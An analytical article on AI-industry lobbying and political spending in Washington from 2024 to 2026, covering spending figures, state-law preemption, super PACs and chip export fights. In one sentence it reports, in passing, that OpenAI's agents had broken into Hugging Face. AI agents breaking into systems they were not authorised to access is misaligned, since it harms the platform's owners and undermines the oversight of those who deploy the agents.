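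OpenAI spent more than twice as much as Anthropic on lobbying in 2024. The two spent roughly the same in 2025, and Anthropic has since moved ahead. Anthropic also spent more in the second quarter than Nvidia, which spent $1.25 million, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington* (Stan, 2026). That title slightly overstates OpenAI's position, since OpenAI spent $50,000 less than Nvidia. OpenAI and Anthropic both remain well behind Meta, which spent $5.99 million that quarter and $5.9 million in the next, according to *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026).

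Lobbying spending by the larger technology companies has barely grown. Stan put the combined total for seven of them at $21.25 million in the second quarter, almost the same as in the first. Their AI lobbying may still have grown, because a company can move its lobbyists from privacy to AI without spending more. Axios described such a shift in 2025, with AI displacing older fights over privacy and social media.

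The Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog group, has more recent figures, but they are difficult to match with the filings. In POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists*, published on 21 October 2026, Nick Schwellenbach reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million in the third quarter, 23 per cent more than in the second quarter and 61 per cent more than a year earlier. The 23 per cent rise implies second-quarter spending of about $6.1 million, but the three companies' own totals add up to only $4.42 million.

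Schwellenbach may have added outside firms' income to the companies' totals, which would raise his figure. But Anthropic and OpenAI together paid outside firms only $820,000 in the first quarter. Fees would have had to rise sharply, or Nvidia's would have had to be large, to account for the gap of about $1.7 million. If he used the same method in both quarters, his growth rate is more reliable than his total. Applying that rate to the companies' own reports gives roughly $5.4 million for the third quarter.

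### Counting lobbyists

Tanglis and O'Grady (2026), in *Generative Influence*, a report for Public Citizen, counted lobbyists rather than money spent. They searched House lobbying records from 2020 to 2025 for artificial intelligence, autonomous vehicles, data centres and a few related terms. They found that 3,570 lobbyists, or 26 per cent of all federal lobbyists, reported working on at least one of these subjects in 2025, up from 1,332 in 2022.

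Tanglis and O'Grady also counted each pairing of a lobbyist with a client, so someone who lobbied on AI for five companies counted five times. There were 6,110 pairings in 2025, up from 1,672 in 2022. Comparing the two counts shows that the average AI lobbyist went from about 1.3 AI clients to 1.7. But they sometimes call the pairings "lobbyists". They write that corporate interests accounted for 5,016 lobbyists in 2025, which is more than the number of people in their whole study. Quoting 6,110 as the number of people overstates it by 71 per cent.

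Their yearly figures also show that the boom began before Trump returned to office. The number of individual lobbyists rose by 66 per cent in 2023, the year after ChatGPT's release, when Joe Biden was president. It then rose by 40 per cent in 2024 and 15 per cent in 2025. The number of clients followed a similar pattern, nearly doubling in 2023 and reaching 1,024 in 2025.

Tanglis and O'Grady count a quarter of all lobbyists as working on AI, but AI's share of lobbying spending is much smaller. Bloomberg Government put all federal lobbying at about $5.3 billion in 2025, and its $130 million figure for AI is about 2.5 per cent of that. The comparison is rough, because the AI figure omits companies' in-house spending. But most of the difference is probably due to Tanglis and O'Grady's method, which counts a lobbyist who mentioned AI in one report and spent most of the year on hospital funding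 the same as one who worked only on AI. They acknowledge that AI was only part of these lobbyists' work. They also warn of an undercount, since a client that writes "energy infrastructure" may be lobbying on data centres.

Public Citizen wants AI regulated, and Tanglis and O'Grady conclude that the surge in lobbyists has "effectively throttled" federal regulation. Their data cannot support that conclusion, because they counted the people who lobbied on AI, some of whom were asking for regulation.

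### How much of K Street's boom is due to AI

AI lobbying grew along with almost every other kind of lobbying. Politico published stories on K Street's revenue in July and October 2025 and January 2026. Oprysko was covering the subject for Politico at the time, and the October story refers readers to her newsletter for the full rankings. But the bylines are unconfirmed, so none of the stories should be attributed to her.

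Politico's July story *K Street rakes in record cash thanks to Trump* attributes the boom mainly to the new administration. Ballard Partners, whose former employees include Trump's chief of staff, earned $20.6 million in the second quarter, more than four times as much as a year earlier. Lobbyists said clients were worried about executive orders, tariffs and the Republican tax and spending bill. The story mentions AI only in passing, as a more glamorous subject than the trade and budget questions that were bringing in work.

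The October story, Politico's *The swamp gets rich off of Trump upheaval*, puts trade and access to the White House first. Tariffs appeared in 350 filings in the third quarter, three times as many as a year before, while AI is listed among the matters awaiting time in Congress. Continental Strategy grew from nearly $400,000 to $8.3 million in a year, but its founder, Carlos Trujillo, said, "Our growth isn't driven by any specific policies or issues". Trujillo credited the firm's reputation and staff, though Politico pointed to its ties to Trump.

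By January AI had become more prominent. *Trump 2.0 Unleashes a Gusher on K Street* (2026), the law firm Holland & Knight's summary of the third story, lists uncertainty over AI regulation among the causes, alongside tariffs, renewable energy tax credits and affordability. But Paul Stimers, a lobbyist at the firm, talked about tariffs and said it was "hard to think of a client" without questions about them.

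None of this gives a percentage for AI, but the sums give some idea of scale. According to Bloomberg Government, AI-related revenue was about $10 million higher in the last quarter of 2025 than a year earlier. Ballard's quarterly revenue alone had risen by more than $15 million in the year to the second quarter. Sludge's *K Street's Trump Boom* (2026) found that six firms led by Trump's fundraisers or former staff earned $145 million from new clients in 2025, more than all of K Street's AI-related revenue that year. Bloomberg Government also found that filings on trade rose by 42 per cent in 2025 and those on tax by 20 per cent.

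AI was therefore a secondary cause of the boom in 2025. It may have mattered more in 2026, when the first-quarter estimate was higher, but the break in Bloomberg Government's figures makes that hard to judge. The causes also can't be separated cleanly, because they overlap in the same contracts. The fees that OpenAI paid Miller Strategies and Anthropic paid Continental and Ballard count as AI-related revenue in one analysis and as earnings of Trump-linked firms in another.

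## Working out who is on which side: safety rules, state laws and chip exports

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a nonprofit that wants stricter AI rules, began lobbying in March 2024. A U.S. Senate record lists the subject of its lobbying as "the responsible governance of artificial intelligence and other emerging technologies". Registrants don't have to state a position, but a few do. In one registration on ProPublica, a group that is apparently the Center for AI Policy says it will "support legislation that mitigates catastrophic risks" from advanced AI. For most clients, though, a reporter has to work out the position from public statements, donations and votes.

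Reporters have had to work out who is on which side in disputes over safety rules, state laws and chip exports. No story on these disputes has a confirmed Oprysko byline, and the reporting below is by other journalists.

### Safety groups

The Center for AI Policy and the Center for AI Safety, two nonprofits that warn of catastrophe from advanced AI, registered their first lobbyists in late 2023. Politico's Brendan Bordelon reported in *AI doomsayers funded by billionaires ramp up lobbying* that each spent close to $100,000 on lobbying in the last three months of that year. The Center for AI Policy wanted a law that would make developers liable for "severe harms", require permits for "high-risk" systems and let regulators pause projects in an emergency. Nathan Calvin, senior policy counsel at the Center for AI Safety's lobbying arm, said the risks of AI "remain neglected".

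Their funders included Open Philanthropy, which Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz finances, and Lightspeed Grants, which Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn backs. Without lobbying directly, Open Philanthropy was already influential in Washington through grants and fellowships, which lobbying reports do not cover. In October 2023, Bordelon's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* reported that Open Philanthropy paid the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Open Philanthropy also gave more than $15 million that year to the RAND Corporation, a think tank that helped draft President Biden's executive order on AI.

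Critics of the two groups said that talk of extinction distracted Congress from job losses and discrimination, and that the groups' proposals would benefit the leading labs by keeping smaller companies out of the market. The second criticism has some logic, since a company with a large legal department can handle a permit system more easily than a start-up can. But the rules would bind the leading labs first, because they build the systems most likely to count as high-risk.

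The Center for AI Policy replied that the large technology companies were lobbying to block all mandatory safeguards and had made no effort to improve them. If so, the companies that would supposedly benefit from the policy were fighting it. That answer is weaker now that the labs have taken different positions. TechCentral.ie, an Irish technology site, describes Anthropic as promoting tighter regulation and OpenAI as trying to stop states from passing their own AI laws. The critics' charge therefore fits Anthropic better than OpenAI. Carney (2026) made a version of it in September in a Washington Examiner column, *It's not 'regulatory capture' by the AI giants*, arguing that big business doesn't need to capture regulations that it created. Anthropic's support for a rule is a reason to ask who gains from it, but it doesn't show that the rule is bad or that the safety groups proposed it on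 Anthropic's behalf.

A Substack essay, *Once You See the Big Tech Bias*, criticized Bordelon for reporting the safety groups' lobbying spending but not their opponents'. The criticism is fair, since OpenAI alone reported $260,000 for the same three months, more than the two nonprofits combined. OpenAI was also a newcomer with far fewer lobbyists than the big technology companies. Christopher Padilla, IBM's chief lobbyist, boasted that his team had "simply outmaneuvered" the safety lobby, according to another Substack essay, *The Influence Machine*.

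The recent conduct of Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) is also hard to reconcile with the idea that safety groups serve the leading labs in general. In July 2026 its president, Brad Carson, helped lead a letter asking President Trump to investigate OpenAI, whose agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. ARI's *In the News* page lists the letter, a framework for governing AI that the group published in August, and a 50-state campaign that began in September. The letter is weaker evidence of independence from Anthropic, which competes with OpenAI. Carson also speaks for Public First Action, an election-spending group that Anthropic funds.

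### The fight over state laws

The safety groups and much of the industry clashed in 2025 over preemption, in which a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject. That spring the House passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing AI laws for ten years. Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, tried to pass a version in the Senate.

Lobbying records did little to show who wanted the moratorium. Hillier, in *Feeling the Elephant*, looked for filings on preemption and found that nearly all of them concerned financial institutions. Many companies also left most of the argument to trade associations such as the US Chamber of Commerce, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Titans Flex Clout to Leverage Tax Bill to Override State Laws*.

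The companies' written submissions on federal AI policy were more informative. Obsolete's *Inside Tech's Risky Gamble to Kill State AI Regulations for a Decade* found that the trade group TechNet had asked for a moratorium on state laws about frontier models until national standards existed. Amazon complained of a "growing patchwork" of rules but did not ask for preemption, and neither Microsoft nor Anthropic mentioned preemption. Amazon, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta all belonged to TechNet. But Semafor reported in 2025 that Anthropic was working against the moratorium, so anyone who had inferred its position from TechNet's would have been wrong.

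Opponents of the moratorium included 40 state attorneys general and 17 Republican governors, according to Inside Privacy, a law firm's blog. Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, negotiated a compromise with Cruz that would have cut the moratorium to five years, exempted some state laws and applied only to states that took a share of $500 million in federal AI funding. Blackburn then backed out, saying that without a federal privacy law the provision could let Big Tech "continue to exploit kids, creators, and conservatives", according to FGS Global (2025), a consultancy.

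On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium, as Mintz's *Senate Strikes 10-Year State Law Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill* (2025) recorded. The tally greatly overstates how many senators opposed preemption in principle. Several senators had wanted some kind of moratorium, but at most one of them voted to keep it. By then the compromise had collapsed and there was little to gain from defending it.

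Republicans tried again in November 2025, when House leaders considered attaching preemption to the annual defence bill, as the Center for American Progress noted in *Moratoriums and Federal Preemption of State Artificial Intelligence Laws Pose Serious Risks*. When that failed too, Trump issued an executive order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, which Tanglis and O'Grady date to 11 December.

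An executive order cannot override a state law by itself, but the administration can go to court. In 2026 the Justice Department joined a case against Colorado's AI law. Jung (2026) wrote in *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption* that Colorado's attorney general agreed to pause enforcement the same day and a court blocked it three days later. State lawmakers then advanced a narrower replacement. In Colorado, at least, the administration got much of what it wanted without Congress.

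The administration still wanted a federal law, and on 20 March 2026 it sent Congress a framework for one. Kate Ackley's story on the reaction, Bloomberg Government's *Trump AI Framework Will Supercharge Work—for Lobbyists* (2026), shows how a reporter can help readers judge a source. Ackley quoted Bruce Mehlman's praise for the framework and then named some of his clients, including a16z Capital Management, part of Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that favours preemption. But she named no clients for Tony Samp of DLA Piper, who said the administration's proposals had "matured". Samp had registered to lobby for OpenAI in 2023. A critic, Robert Weissman of Public Citizen, called the framework "hollow" apart from its preemption of state laws.

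On 4 June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released the most detailed proposal so far, a 269-page draft bill. It would make large developers address and disclose "catastrophic" risks, and would bar states for three years from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models", according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. ARI and another safety group organised a letter against the bill's preemption clause, and more than 200 state lawmakers had signed it within two weeks of the draft's release.

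Companies were also talking to the people who would write the final text. Shaw (2026), in *Staffers Drafting Federal AI Bill Took Industry-Funded Trip to Visit Tech Giants*, reported that a dozen congressional aides had flown to Austin to meet executives and lobbyists from Google, Nvidia, Dell and other companies that supported preemption, a kind of trip that quarterly lobbying reports have no entry for.

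The draft's chances looked poor. Semafor's reporters found it hard to imagine a deal in an election year. The Republican Senate leader, John Thune, warned that many senators worried about trampling on states' rights, and his Democratic counterpart, Chuck Schumer, saw little room in the calendar, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. In mid-September, Bullis (2026) wrote in *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch* that members had introduced dozens of AI bills in the two chambers. In November the industry's main super PAC network was still campaigning for a national rulebook, which strongly suggests that Congress had not passed one.

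### One national rule or fifty

The two sides disagree less about a national rule than their slogans suggest. Supporters of preemption say that companies cannot sensibly follow different AI laws in every state. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2025), which fought the moratorium, conceded that preemption would "in principle" bring consistent rules and simpler compliance. Peter Salib, an adviser to the Center for AI Safety, told S&P Global that one set of laws would be better than 50 but that the moratorium did not offer one.

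They disagree about what would replace the state laws. The 2025 moratorium would have suspended those laws without setting a federal standard. A critic quoted in Tech Brew's *Trump and congressional GOP revive push to block state AI laws* (2025) said the aim was to "ban states from doing anything" and leave the public waiting for Congress. That was a strong objection, because Congress seldom passes technology laws. It is weaker against the Obernolte–Trahan draft, which includes federal duties, a shorter ban and a narrower list of forbidden laws. The argument over that draft is about whether its duties are strict enough to be worth three years without state laws on model development, a harder question on which people who agree about the risks could reasonably differ.

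### Leading the Future and Public First Action

Leading the Future, a network of super PACs that wants light regulation and one set of national rules, launched in August 2025 with about $100 million. Fortune (2025) named its first backers as Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. By April 2026 the network had raised more than $140 million, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). Stan (2026) reported in *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* that the firm's founders, Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, gave $25 million each and that Brockman and his wife, Anna, were also among the largest donors.

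On the other side, Public First Action is a 501(c)(4) nonprofit tied to three super PACs. It supports state AI laws and opposes federal attempts to freeze them "without adequate federal safeguards". In June 2026 it announced it had raised $80 million, above its original goal of $50 million. Half came from Anthropic, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave another $1 million, according to Arizona Capitol Times (2026).

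The networks' largest fight was over the Democratic primary in New York's 12th Congressional District, in Manhattan. One candidate, state legislator Alex Bores, had co-written the RAISE Act, New York's AI safety law. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Bores, and Public First spent about $15 million in support, by Stan's account. Bores came second in June to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety. Leading the Future had defeated a prominent opponent, but Lasher's views on AI were not obviously more welcome to it.

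Rogelberg (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war*, put the cost higher, perhaps because that total includes more committees. The title is also a little loose, because Brockman's donations were personal and do not make OpenAI a donor. In October, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

Anthropic gave company money, but its first $20 million "cannot be used to influence federal elections", according to *The Influence Machine*. *The Influence Machine* also found that at least $5.5 million that Public First Action passed to super PACs came from donors the group had not named. We therefore can't assume that Anthropic's first gift paid for advertisements supporting Bores. Restricted money can still help a campaign indirectly by covering other costs, which frees unrestricted donations for elections.

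By the summer, 25 of the 28 candidates backed by Leading the Future had won their primaries, one had lost and two were still waiting to compete, according to a CNBC story posted by the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu. Public First Action had backed candidates in 11 races, and only Bores had lost. These results are weak evidence of influence, because a group can raise its success rate by supporting people who would have won anyway. Leading the Future did much the same in the autumn, when it spent about $10 million, mostly on safe seats.

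Competitive races are a better test, and the industry's candidates did badly in them in November. Super PACs linked to Leading the Future put $4.8 million behind Darline Graham, a Republican running for the Senate in South Carolina. Graham lost to Annie Andrews, a Democrat who had nicknamed her "Data Center Darline". *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) put the AI money in that race at nearly $4.1 million. White also found that the side backed by cryptocurrency and AI super PACs had lost nine of the twelve competitive races called by the next morning. That count doesn't reflect AI money alone, since cryptocurrency groups spent more than $64 million on the Ohio Senate race.

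Public First did slightly better in the races White lists. It had opposed a Colorado Republican who lost and had supported a Nebraska senator in a primary who later won re-election, but a candidate it had backed in an Alabama primary lost in November. Three races are too few to show that its message worked. Democrats also had a good night overall, and in the closest contests most Republicans backed by either network lost. Sataua (2026) reports in *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* that AI super PACs spent $79 million over the whole cycle, most of it before November. Leading the Future had just over $20 million left after the election.

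Party does little to predict which candidates these donors support. In *These are the candidates attracting the most AI money in the midterms*, Rouhandeh (2026) calculated from election filings that groups promoting AI had spent $18.5 million on Republicans and $11 million on Democrats by late October.

### Chip exports

Large technology companies opposed one another on chip exports. Nvidia, which designs most of the chips used to train AI models, lobbied on "semiconductor trade and AI export controls", according to Legis1's summary of its filing. Nvidia made its position clear by campaigning publicly against the GAIN AI Act.

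Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, led the measure, which senators tried to attach to the defence bill in 2025. It would have required chipmakers to offer American customers their export-controlled advanced AI chips before selling them to China or another country under a US arms embargo, according to Bloomberg Law's *Nvidia Scores Lobbying Win as Congress Rejects Chip Export Bill* (2025).

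Supporters said American buyers faced shortages and should come first. Bloomberg Government's *AI Chip Export Limits on Nvidia Gain Support Before Senate Vote* (2025) quoted a description of the bill as "measured, technical, and time-sensitive". Members of Congress who wanted a harder line on China also hoped to keep the chips from its military. CCE Online News, a little-known site, said Microsoft and Amazon backed the bill to secure their own supplies. The explanation is plausible, because both companies buy enormous numbers of AI chips for their cloud businesses.

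Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, argued against the bill. TechRadar's *Nvidia boss Jensen Huang steers Trump, Congress against AI chip limits* explained that the bill would have made Nvidia delay foreign orders while it confirmed that no American demand was outstanding. David Sacks, the White House AI adviser, argued that selling more chips abroad strengthened American technology. The administration also feared that the bill would conflict with recent chip deals with China, according to Akin's *White House Pushes Back on GAIN AI Act* (2025).

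Much of this depends on how scarce the chips were. If American customers could already buy all they wanted, the bill would have added paperwork and delay for little benefit. Otherwise, it would have come close to banning sales to China for as long as the shortage lasted. Bloomberg Government's *White House Asks Congress to Reject Bill Curbing Nvidia Exports* (2025) took the second view, describing the bill as an effective bar on some of Nvidia's sales.

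Lawmakers left the measure out of the defence bill in early December. News reports called this a victory for Nvidia and noted that Huang had met Trump and members of Congress on 3 December, but those meetings probably did not decide the outcome. Two weeks earlier, Axios (2025), in *White House moves to block bill restricting AI chip exports*, had put the measure's chances at "slim to none" because the White House was lobbying against it. Nvidia may have helped to persuade the White House, but Sacks had been fighting the measure since at least September and had reasons of his own.

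That month Trump also said he would let Nvidia sell its H200 chip to approved customers in China. The H200 is more powerful than the models Nvidia could previously export. On 10 December, Mehlman and technology executives met Trump at the White House and pressed for more exports of AI chips, according to Bloomberg Government. Supporters of tighter limits turned to another bill, the SAFE Act, which Transport Topics' *Nvidia's Lobbying Pays Off in AI Export Fight* described as pending. It would write the existing limits into law, making them harder for a president to relax. The hardware site 3DTested pointed out that China's own restrictions on importing Nvidia's chips reduced the value of the company's success in Washington.

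The dispute over exports continued into 2026, and export controls were among the main subjects of Anthropic's lobbying that spring, according to Axios.
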